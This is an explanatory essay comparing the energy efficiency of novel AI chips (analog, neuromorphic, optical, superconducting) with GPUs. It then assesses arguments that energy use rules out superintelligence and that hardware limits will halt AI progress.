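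Chen and colleagues save energy by using high resolution only for the outputs where errors most harm the model. They estimate that multiplying by a model's fixed weights this way is about seven times as energy-efficient as on an 8-bit digital system, with negligible loss of accuracy. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware and excludes other work, such as attention over a user's earlier tokens. Two of the three authors also work for EnCharge AI, which sells analog chips. Digital accelerators can now use fewer than 8 bits, and Rubin is twice as efficient at 4 bits as at 8. A similar gain in the digital baseline would halve the estimated advantage.

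Language models often use low-precision floating-point numbers, which make conversion harder because they span a wide range of sizes. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rescaling signals inside the array. In the paper's energy model, this covers 4 more bits of range without using more energy.

Much of the advantage disappears on complete chips. HERMES, a 64-core research chip from IBM, does 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its precise mode and 9.8 trillion in its coarse mode, according to Katti and colleagues' table. The H100 does 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, according to its datasheet. The table lists twice that for the H100 because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. HERMES used older 14-nanometre technology, so a modern version would do better, but the H100's power rating also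 includes 80 gigabytes of memory that HERMES does not have.

Katti and colleagues consider converters a smaller problem for HERMES than its memory cells, which vary in conductance and hold too few weights. Chen and colleagues call converters the critical bottleneck. They probably disagree because of differences in the cells. Designs that add up charge on metal capacitors are accurate enough that the converter becomes the limit, but they often store weights in SRAM, which takes up a lot of space.

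For large models, capacity may be the most serious obstacle. Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that the American company TetraMem has finished designing the MLX300, an analog chip that can hold 64 million 4-bit weights. A model with 70 billion weights would need almost 1,100 of them. With fewer chips, weights would have to be loaded from outside during the computation, and moving them would again use energy. TetraMem's target of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule is for audio, vision and small language models.

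EnCharge's EN100, which fits on a small plug-in card, has a target of 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion operations per joule (Peddie 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). Based on Rubin's datasheet, the EN100 would be about three times as efficient as Rubin if these are 8-bit operations, but only 1.3 to 1.6 times as efficient if they are 4-bit.

### Computing only when signals arrive

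Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which are inactive most of the time. Each artificial neuron adds up the weighted pulses, or spikes, that reach it and sends its own spike when the total passes a threshold. Few transistors switch in neurons that receive no spikes, which lowers the activity factor α in the formula for dynamic power.

The method works best when most of the input can be ignored. An event camera, for example, reports only the pixels whose brightness has changed, so a chip processing its output has almost nothing to compute when the scene is still. Katti and colleagues describe an insect-sized drone that Intel's Loihi chip controls using this kind of visual data, and they expect the technology to spread first in robots and battery-powered sensors.

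A dense language model uses all its weights for every token, which leaves few circuits idle. In 2025, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues addressed this by adapting a 370-million-weight language model to Loihi 2. The model avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers, the standard type of language model, running on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. The comparison did not include a data-centre accelerator, where many users share each read of the weights.

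According to its specifications, Loihi 2 does 15 trillion operations per joule, about five times as many as the H100 at 8 bits. Rubin has closed most of that gap at 8 bits and all of it at 4 bits. Loihi 2 is small, so it would take 58 of the chips to match the 8-bit speed of one H100.

Mamaluy and colleagues note that neuromorphic chips made from digital CMOS have the same device limits as other digital CMOS chips. Their transistors lose as much energy per switch and their wires need as much charge, so they save energy only by doing less work, and how much they save depends on the task. Spiking networks are also hard to train, and most neuromorphic chips run models trained on GPUs.

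### Light and superconductors

An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness of light. A component that dims a beam by an adjustable amount multiplies the beam's number by a weight, and a detector adds up the beams that fall on it. Light doesn't have to charge a wire as it travels, so sending a signal across the chip takes little extra energy.

The laser uses little energy. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons has an error of about √N, and telling 256 levels apart takes roughly 256², or 65,000, photons. In the infrared, that many photons carry about 8 femtojoules. If a tenth of the light reaches the detector and the laser turns a fifth of its electricity into light, each result takes around 420 femtojoules of electricity. Spread over 256 multiplications, that is less than 2 femtojoules each. Converting every input into light and every output back into digital form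 takes much more energy, for the same reasons as in analog memory.

In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described a working photonic processor that ran BERT, an older language model. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of laser light. Even ignoring the laser's own losses, that is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's figure.

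Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, and their switches use very little energy, but they have to be kept extremely cold. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy.

By the formula for chillers, moving a joule of heat from −269°C to a 27°C room takes at least 71 joules of work. Large helium refrigerators need several times more, which would reduce the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips to a few thousand. Refrigeration also rules out any net energy saving from a lower Landauer limit. The limit is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator multiplies the total energy by 72.

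A several-thousand-fold advantage would still be enormous, but so far it applies only to a single bit. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 560 billion bits to store them. If the weights stayed in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, reading them would take as much energy as it does today.

### The test of a large model

None of these approaches appears to have trained or served a large AI model with less total energy than a current accelerator.

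| Approach | AI models run on real hardware | Main obstacle for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | none known | recycling kilowatts of power without large losses |
| Analog in-memory | ALBERT, a small language model | too few weights per chip, costly conversion |
| Neuromorphic | drone control, a 370-million-weight language model | dense models leave few circuits idle |
| Optical | BERT | conversion to and from light |
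| Superconducting | none known | memory capacity and refrigeration |

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of the language model ALBERT on a 14-nanometre analog chip. ALBERT has thousands of times fewer weights than the largest current models.

In *CHIPSMORE*, Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that combines analog and digital in-memory computing. In the simulation, it was 27 times as energy-efficient as an H100 when running Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. According to datasheets, Rubin is already about three times as efficient as the H100 at 8-bit precision, which would reduce the system's lead to about nine times. The result also depends on how busy the simulation kept the GPU, because an H100's energy per token varies greatly with the number of users it serves.

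The American company Extropic claims even more. Its Z1 chip runs at such low voltage that its bits flip at random, and it computes by averaging many of these flips. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports a more than 100-fold gain over GPUs for models that are designed to suit the chip and are only "transformer-like". The figure is closer to a projection than a measurement, because the article explores how Z1 could be used alongside ordinary accelerators.

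There is even less evidence on training. The Chinese company Anatrix has an analog chip, the AX100, that solves a matrix equation by representing it as a circuit and reading the answer once the circuit settles. In company tests, the chip reduced the computation needed to update the weights of two models by 92% and 56%, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The article doesn't give the size of the models or the energy used for a whole training run.

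In-memory computing seems most likely to pass the test first, at least for inference, because it reduces the movement of weights and companies are already making chips. But conventional accelerators keep improving, and at 29 to 40% a year they would erase a sevenfold advantage in six to eight years, about as long as a new kind of chip might take to reach data centres. If conventional progress slows now that 4-bit arithmetic is in use, the alternatives will have more time.

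## The argument that energy use rules out superintelligent AI

A human brain runs on about 12 watts, a sixtieth of the H100's power rating. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that present chips are too inefficient for superintelligence, which they define as any artificial system significantly more intelligent than humans. They calculate that such a system would need at least 800 times as much power as the United States can generate. They consider it possible in principle, and suggest that machines made of organic molecules and organised like living tissue might one day be efficient enough.

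### The equation

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations. A machine can equal a brain, on this view, only if it does equally complex computation in the same time, and present chips use far more energy than brains to do it. A superintelligence would also have to beat all of humanity working together, since people solve hard problems in groups, and it would have to win by a clear margin. Stiefel and Coggan multiply these requirements together:

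power = 12 W × f × G × s

Here f is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains to match, and s is the margin of superiority. They set f at 2.7 × 10¹³. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and people often compare the gap between humans and a superintelligence to the gap between apes and humans. For G they use either a single brain, which they call the much more optimistic assumption, or the world's 8 billion:

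12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

American power stations had a capacity of about 1.2 × 10¹² watts in 2022. The larger result is about 2% of the Sun's total output.

Stiefel and Coggan liken their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying uncertain factors. They invite readers to substitute their own values, but predict that any reasonable choice will still give a power requirement far beyond that of a large industrial country.

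### A simulated mouse cortex

The size of both results comes mostly from f. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew about 270 kilowatts and needed more than 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, to reproduce one second of brain activity. Each simulated second therefore took

270,000 W × 28,800 s ≈ 7.8 × 10⁹ J

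A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same method would need 7.8 × 10¹³ joules for a second of human brain activity. A living brain uses 12 joules in the same time. The ratio, f, is therefore about 6.5 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value.

The difference seems to be an arithmetic error in the paper. It scales the computer's power up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain and gives this as 9 × 10⁸ times the brain's 12 watts. The correct ratio is 2.25 × 10⁸, and the published figure would require a 3-watt brain. The paper then multiplies by 30,000 because the simulation runs so slowly. Correcting the error lowers the result to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts for one brain and 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts for humanity, which are still impossible amounts of power.

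Stiefel and Coggan think even their own value of f is too low, because the simulation left out learning and much of the chemistry inside cells, and because some of the brain's 12 watts keeps cells alive instead of computing.

But f also depends heavily on the computer and the software. In November 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds, according to GeekWire. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load, so each simulated second would take about 1 billion joules, an eighth of the Blue Brain figure. The comparison is loose because the two models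 include different things, but f fell even though mouse brains were no less efficient than before.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan compare thinking to pulling a cart. A car is built differently from an ox, but moving the cart a given distance takes the same work. The analogy would support their argument if they had measured the energy needed to think. Their measurement is closer to the energy needed to simulate a brain, which is like simulating the ox's muscles instead of moving the cart.

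The problem with this comparison is that reversing it makes the chip look far more efficient than the brain. If a person imitated an H100 with pencil and paper and took ten seconds for each multiplication, their brain, at 12 watts, would use 120 joules per operation. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules. That makes the chip 170 trillion times as efficient, a bigger ratio than Stiefel and Coggan found in the brain's favour. Both ratios are large because imitating one kind of machine on another wastes a lot of energy.

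There is also a physical reason to think that most of the simulation's arithmetic has no counterpart in the brain. If the Blue Brain computer ran at its stated speed throughout, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 12 watts can erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. Unless the brain computes reversibly, which nobody has shown, it can't be doing anywhere near 4 × 10²³ operations a second.

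The physicist Lawrence Krauss similarly argued in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity used. He wrote that chips would need 40 doublings of efficiency, or about 120 years, to catch up with the brain. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) replied that Krauss's figure implied some 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. He also cited Koomey's law, under which efficiency doubles about twice as fast as Krauss assumed, although that pace had already slowed by 2016.

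Sandberg's main objection was that a human and a machine need not spend the same energy on the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds, because the person represents each item slowly and redundantly. Even a model of a neuron can be simplified to need far less computation. The detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may still give the right behaviour. He concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that such efficiency is possible.

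Today's hardware would need far less power than Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a typical value for current AI systems, 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would take 400 megawatts, about a third of the power supplied for computing at Colossus 2. Much of the improvement comes from a change in the type of machine, because Krauss's figure matched the efficiency of the average computer in 2015, not the best accelerator.

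Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that a machine could emulate what the brain does without copying its biology. They agree that it need not copy the details, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They write that a single neuron's responses are so complicated that the simple artificial neurons of AI software "will certainly not suffice". Emulation might save a factor of 1,000, they say, but that would not solve the problem.

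A 1,000-fold saving would not be enough for all of humanity, but it would reduce the corrected result for one brain to 2.3 × 10¹¹ watts, a fifth of American generating capacity. The paper also doesn't explain why the saving should stop at 1,000. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for emulating a human brain, depending on how much biological detail is needed. With a range that wide, the calculation "will give you any answer you want", as Sandberg put it.

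### What AI systems use per task

AI systems now do work that would take a person hours, and several groups have estimated how much energy they use. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of these estimates, lists 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI's chief executive has given the same figure for a ChatGPT query and that Google has given 0.24 watt-hours for a typical Gemini prompt.

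Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use other software, need far more energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy used by a server with two Blackwell GPUs as it worked on one job at a time. The jobs included SWE-bench tasks, in which a model must fix faults in real software, and problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The table compares these figures with those for a brain that uses 12 watts.

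| Task | Energy (Wh) | Time in which a brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1.7 minutes |
| MATH-500 mathematics problem, one at a time | 15 | 1.2 hours |
| AIME problem, one at a time | 87 | 7 hours |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 12.5 hours |
| SWE-bench task, one at a time | 830 | 69 hours |
| A developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 | 179 hours |

The figures for single jobs are high because each job had the server to itself. In the same study, each token of the software tasks took 63 times as much energy as a token on a server handling many requests at once. *TokWatt* gives rough ranges for agents, 60 to 290 watt-hours for a delegated task and 1,200 to 5,900 for the developer's day, and bases each on only one or two estimates. One of the two estimates for the developer's day probably comes from Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic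 AI*, which gives the same range. That article uses logs of its author's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate about 3,000 watt-hours on an average day.

A human brain uses 96 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, and a developer's agents use about 22 times as much. AIME contestants have 12 minutes per problem on average, during which the brain uses 2.4 watt-hours. The server used 36 times that per problem. A short chat answer may well take less energy than a person would use to write it.

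If f were 2.7 × 10¹³, a computer would need about 2,600 terawatt-hours for one day of human-level thought. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in all of 2024, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026).

Stiefel and Coggan would not accept these tasks as a test. They exclude success in limited fields, including writing text, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, with agency and the capacity to adapt. They wrote that even building a footpath took more computing performance than any AI system had in 2023. Coding agents don't meet that standard, but writing software and solving competition problems take a human brain's full attention, and computers now do both using tens of times the brain's energy, not trillions of times. A defender of the premise would have to explain why the remaining abilities need so much more energy.

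### The equation with a different brain estimate

Instead of simulating a brain, one can estimate how much computing would be enough to do what it does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several ways of doing this, with advice from more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce its performance. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the number of signals each one receives per second (about one) and by the number of operations needed to process each signal. Another method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up the computing required to the whole brain.

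Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the people he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. Sharma prefers an estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

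An efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule is a fair figure for AI hardware in use. Sharma adopts it for 2026 to allow for cooling, memory and idle time, and the example of the one-gigawatt site came to 1.2 × 10¹². One brain's worth of computing then takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹² FLOP per joule = 1,000 W

That makes f about 83. With the margin of 3, matching one brain takes 3 kilowatts, and matching all 8 billion people takes 24 terawatts.

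| FLOP/s to match one brain | One brain, margin of 3 | All humanity, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 30 W | 0.24 TW |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 kW | 24 TW |
| 10¹⁷ | 300 kW | 2,400 TW |
| 10²¹ | 3 GW | 24 million TW |

Most of the fall from 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts to 3 kilowatts comes from doing about 400 million times less arithmetic than the detailed simulation. The remaining factor of about 185 comes from more efficient hardware, since the Blue Brain computer did only about 5 billion operations per joule, probably at higher precision. Fugaku illustrates the gap between the two ways of counting. By Carlsmith's central estimate, it has the raw speed of more than 400 human brains, but it can't simulate a mouse cortex in real time.

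One Rubin accelerator, with its share of the rack, draws about three kilowatts. At that level, electricity clearly does not prevent a machine from doing as much useful computation as a person. Even if matching one brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, the machine needs 3 gigawatts, about 0.25% of American generating capacity. So the prediction that power demand exceeds a country's supply under every reasonable set of assumptions is wrong for a single brain.

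The 3 kilowatts covers only arithmetic on busy hardware, but a brain-sized model would also need a great deal of memory. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of weights across a large GPU takes almost 3 kilojoules. Doing that 100 times a second for a single user would take 300 kilowatts. Running many copies at once, as is done with today's language models, would let them share each read. With 1,000 copies, memory adds only about 300 watts to each.

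The estimate also leaves out training. At the H100's datasheet efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 20 gigawatt-hours, as much as the brains of almost 10,000 people use in their first twenty years. But a company can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

The energy argument is much harder to dismiss in the case of all of humanity. Sharma puts the world's total energy use, including fuel for transport and heating, at about 20 terawatts, of which data centres use 0.047 terawatts. Nobody could supply computers with the required 24 terawatts today. Hardware 10 to 20 times as efficient, which seems plausible with the transistors the industry already plans, would lower the requirement to between 1.2 and 2.4 terawatts, or one to two times American generating capacity. At the efficiency limit that Ho and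 colleagues estimated for 16-bit operations on conventional chips, the arithmetic would need only about 83 gigawatts. That is less than the 110 gigawatts Sharma quotes as a projection for all data centres in 2030, although memory would raise it considerably.

A better reason to doubt the 24-terawatt figure is that a superintelligence may not need to match 8 billion brains. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the thought of one, but they add up all the brains anyway because they see no precise way to measure a group's thinking. Most of what those brains do also has little to do with humanity's hardest problems. People sleep for a third of the day, control their bodies, and learn what others already know.

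The factor of 3 also fits badly with the factor of 8 billion. If a brain three times the size explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans, then three times the computing power of one human brain, which takes 3 kilowatts, should be enough to produce the gap the paper describes. This comparison leaves out cooperation and accumulated knowledge, which account for much of humans' lead over chimpanzees, but AI systems can also cooperate and learn from the same knowledge. A system with three times the computing power of a million human brains would need 3 gigawatts.

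### How close the brain is to the limits

Cannell draws a different conclusion from the brain's efficiency. He expects AI to match the brain, but not to become vastly more efficient than it. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its kind of computing. Machines would then use up most of the possible improvement just by catching up, and any later rise in their abilities would be slower than if the brain were far from the limit. If the brain used a million times the minimum energy, for example, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI reached human level, perhaps very quickly once AI systems did the engineering.

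Cannell is considering computing that, like the brain's, loses the energy of every signal, as present chips also do. He estimates that a reliable signal in such a system takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each nanometre it travels. That is 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the same as Dally's figure for real chips. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second, so their signals would take 1 watt. Synapses need energy as well, because each one in effect multiplies a signal by a weight. An analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers. Cannell puts the total for the brain's synapses at 0.1 to 1 watt, while the whole brain actually uses 10 or 12 watts.

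His figure for one such multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts, or 1 femtojoule. Ho and colleagues used a different method and got a similar result: their central limit for conventional chips corresponds to about 0.85 femtojoules at 8 bits. If the brain does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on 12 watts, each operation uses 12 femtojoules, so an ideal chip could do arithmetic about 14 times as efficiently as a brain. If the brain does only 10¹⁴, the chip would be about 140 times as efficient. The energy needed to move data to and from memory would reduce the chip's advantage.

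Current chips are closer to the brain's energy efficiency than the 12-watt comparison suggests. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as assumed above, it does about 8 × 10¹³ per joule. That is almost 60 times the H100's datasheet figure at 16 bits, but only four to six times Rubin's at 4 bits. Chips run real workloads well below their datasheet speeds. Sharma allows for this and for higher estimates of how many operations the brain performs, and puts the brain at 30 to 3,000 times more efficient.

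*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes the physics in Cannell's essay. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A reliable bit also needs to use up no more than the minimum if the circuit recovers the rest of its energy. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle take less than a third of an electronvolt instead of 6,000. Cannell's limits are therefore engineering limits, which a future inventor might get around. In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

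That concession matters for the distant future but changes little for the next decade or so, since the best reversible chip so far recovers about 29% of its energy on a simple adder. Cannell's argument is weaker on software, because a better algorithm can get more intelligence out of the same arithmetic, and physical limits don't determine how much more. His evidence that the brain's methods are nearly optimal comes mostly from vision, where artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. He describes this part of his case as softer.

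The most practical objection is that an AI can use more power. A brain runs on the energy its owner gets from food and has to shed its heat into blood already at body temperature. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 has as much power available as 100 million brains use. When a critic in the same discussion suggested making more GPUs, Cannell replied that this takes time and brings diminishing returns, and noted that NVIDIA did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year. SpaceXAI has since installed at least 440,000 accelerators at Colossus 2 alone.

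Efficiency still affects how many such systems the world can run. Cannell estimates that a human-level agent would need about 1 kilowatt or less, and writes that the world could support billions of them if it wanted to. At 1 kilowatt each, a billion agents would use a terawatt, about 20 times the power that all data centres used in 2024.

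## The argument that hardware limits will halt AI progress

AI may stop improving before it reaches human level, even if there is enough power to run billions of human-level agents. In his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that progress will soon stall because chips have stopped getting better. Many people use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean software that matches humans at intellectual work, but Dettmers includes physical work too. He predicted that scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power, would keep working for one or two more years.

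### From moving data to a deadline

Dettmers begins by arguing that, to compute anything useful, a chip must bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help far less with moving it, so memory takes up more and more of each chip. He writes that a designer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but that no memory could supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

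He overstates the problem when he writes that the cost of movement rises with the square of the distance. The delay of a bare wire rises that way, but amplifiers prevent most of that increase, and the energy rises only in proportion to the wire's length. His general point still holds, because fetching a weight for a single user takes far more energy than computing with it.

Dettmers expects little from new model designs either. A transformer has one part that processes each token separately and another, called attention, that combines information from many tokens. He considers this close to the best arrangement that physical hardware allows.

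Dettmers also claims that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he writes, designers have relied on features they can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step), HBM, special circuits for moving blocks of data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He has researched number formats himself and concludes that any further change will trade memory against speed. He allows for some gains from better racks but expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

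The argument rests on the claim that linear progress in many fields needs exponential resources. The reasons given are that concentrated resources interfere with each other and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine earlier ones. In particle physics, for example, experiments cost billions of dollars and have still not explained dark matter. If each equal step in AI performance takes ten times as much computing, three steps take a thousand times as much. Exponentially cheaper chips used to offset this growth. Without them, spending has to grow exponentially.

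*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computing per dollar rose by about 49% a year, so spending must have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year. Suppose buyers now spend $300 billion a year. To keep computing power growing at the same rate for five more years, they would have to spend about $4 trillion in the fifth year if chips keep improving as they have, and $29 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, if chips stop improving. Dettmers is therefore right that a stall would end scaling at its present pace, but even with steady improvement, that pace could not last much longer than a few years.

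### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president of Together AI, answered within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover some of this unused capacity. Fu also called existing models a lagging indicator, because companies had trained them on older hardware and the first clusters of 100,000 or more new GPUs had not yet shown their effect. Together AI sells AI computing, so it has an interest in this view, but low utilisation is easy to confirm.

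Even very large clusters can run far below their peak speed. Musk's xAI had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and used about 11% of their peak speed, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, which cites a person who saw an internal memo. Reaching 20% would have added as much computing power as another 400,000 GPUs running at 11%.

The unused speed is harder to recover than it looks from the percentages. DeepSeek and Meta trained the two models Fu names largely with 8-bit numbers, and an H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. So 20% of the 8-bit peak is the same actual speed as the 40% of the 16-bit peak that Meta had already reported for Llama 3. On these figures, the move to 8 bits hardly changed the actual speed.

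Better software can recover even less performance during inference, because a chip generating tokens spends most of its time waiting for memory. When an H100 runs a model of 70 billion weights for one user, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so even perfect software would use only 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* recommends judging token generation by the share of memory bandwidth in use. Fu's figure for inference is actually good evidence for Dettmers's claim about moving data.

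Software improvements can still raise performance greatly when the original software is poor. SemiAnalysis lists a case in which 26 days of software work raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's throughput on AMD's MI355X accelerator to 110 times its original level, with no change to the chips. The size of that gain must be mostly due to how poor the first version was, and a mature system would gain far less.

In training, raising utilisation from 20% to 50% and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would together give about a fivefold gain. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 16 months of growth. Companies can make this gain only once, like the ones on Dettmers's list. The gains Fu cites would therefore mainly delay the halt in progress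 rather than prevent it, unless new hardware keeps creating room for better software.

The two debated again in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). By then Fu thought AI agents could help write GPU kernels, the small programs that control a chip's arithmetic and data movement. He considered writing them one of the hardest programming jobs. If he is right, AI can help raise utilisation. Dettmers also advised using agents, warning that people who didn't would be left behind.

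### The year after the forecast

Dettmers wrote that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had essentially arrived. NVIDIA's Rubin followed in 2026. At 16 bits, its datasheet efficiency ranges from 3% worse to 24% better than Blackwell Ultra's, depending on its power setting, which fits his claim. At 4 bits, it is 40 to 80% better. Blackwell Ultra already had 4-bit arithmetic, so this gain did not come from adding a new number format, though NVIDIA may have achieved part of it by giving up circuits that handle other formats.

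Memory bandwidth also rose, from 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100 to about 22 on Rubin, so bandwidth per watt at least doubled in four years. But NVIDIA did this largely by giving memory a larger share of the power. At 3.5 picojoules per bit, reading at full speed takes 13% of the H100's power rating and 27 to 34% of Rubin's. That share cannot double many more times, so Dettmers's idea of a gain that runs out seems correct for memory bandwidth.

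In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. If data movement had remained as hard to improve as Dettmers expected, inference capacity should have grown more slowly than arithmetic.

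The claim about cost has proved the least accurate. Computing per dollar has risen by about 50% a year since 2023, five years after it supposedly peaked, although much of that increase came when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

AI also continued to progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The next table lists record scores around and after the post's publication, with the trend Epoch AI fitted to leading models released between September 2024 and June 2026.

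| Release date | Model | Score | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

Dettmers had suggested that Gemini might signal a plateau, and Gemini 3 Pro was slightly below the trend. But in the eleven months after GPT-5.2 Pro, the record rose by 19 points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At the trend of 14 points a year, it would have risen by 13. The latest score is at the upper edge of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that it is a single data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring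 method that month, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average.

One year of scaling has therefore passed without a plateau, and the longer version of the forecast runs until the end of 2027. The index is also an incomplete test of whether AGI is near. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

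The roughly linear rise in index scores fits Dettmers's rule fairly well, since computing grew exponentially over the same period. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. On scales like this one, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem, so a straight line can represent exponential growth in those odds.

### Progress on unchanged chips

The scores also cannot separate better hardware from better software. For that purpose, forecasters use the idea of effective compute:

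effective compute = physical computing × gain from better algorithms

If a new training method reaches the same test score with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations matches a run of 4 × 10²⁶ with the old method. Effective compute has quadrupled without any new chips. The gain usually varies with model size, and a method may save many operations on large models and none on small ones.

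Developers can achieve such gains by choosing better training data or by training a small model on a large model's answers. They can also divide a model into parts and use only a few of them for each token, which saves arithmetic and memory reads. The biggest recent change was to train models to reason through a problem in steps before answering. Leading models without this training gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and those with it have gained 14. No new kind of chip caused the change, though reasoning uses more computing for each answer.

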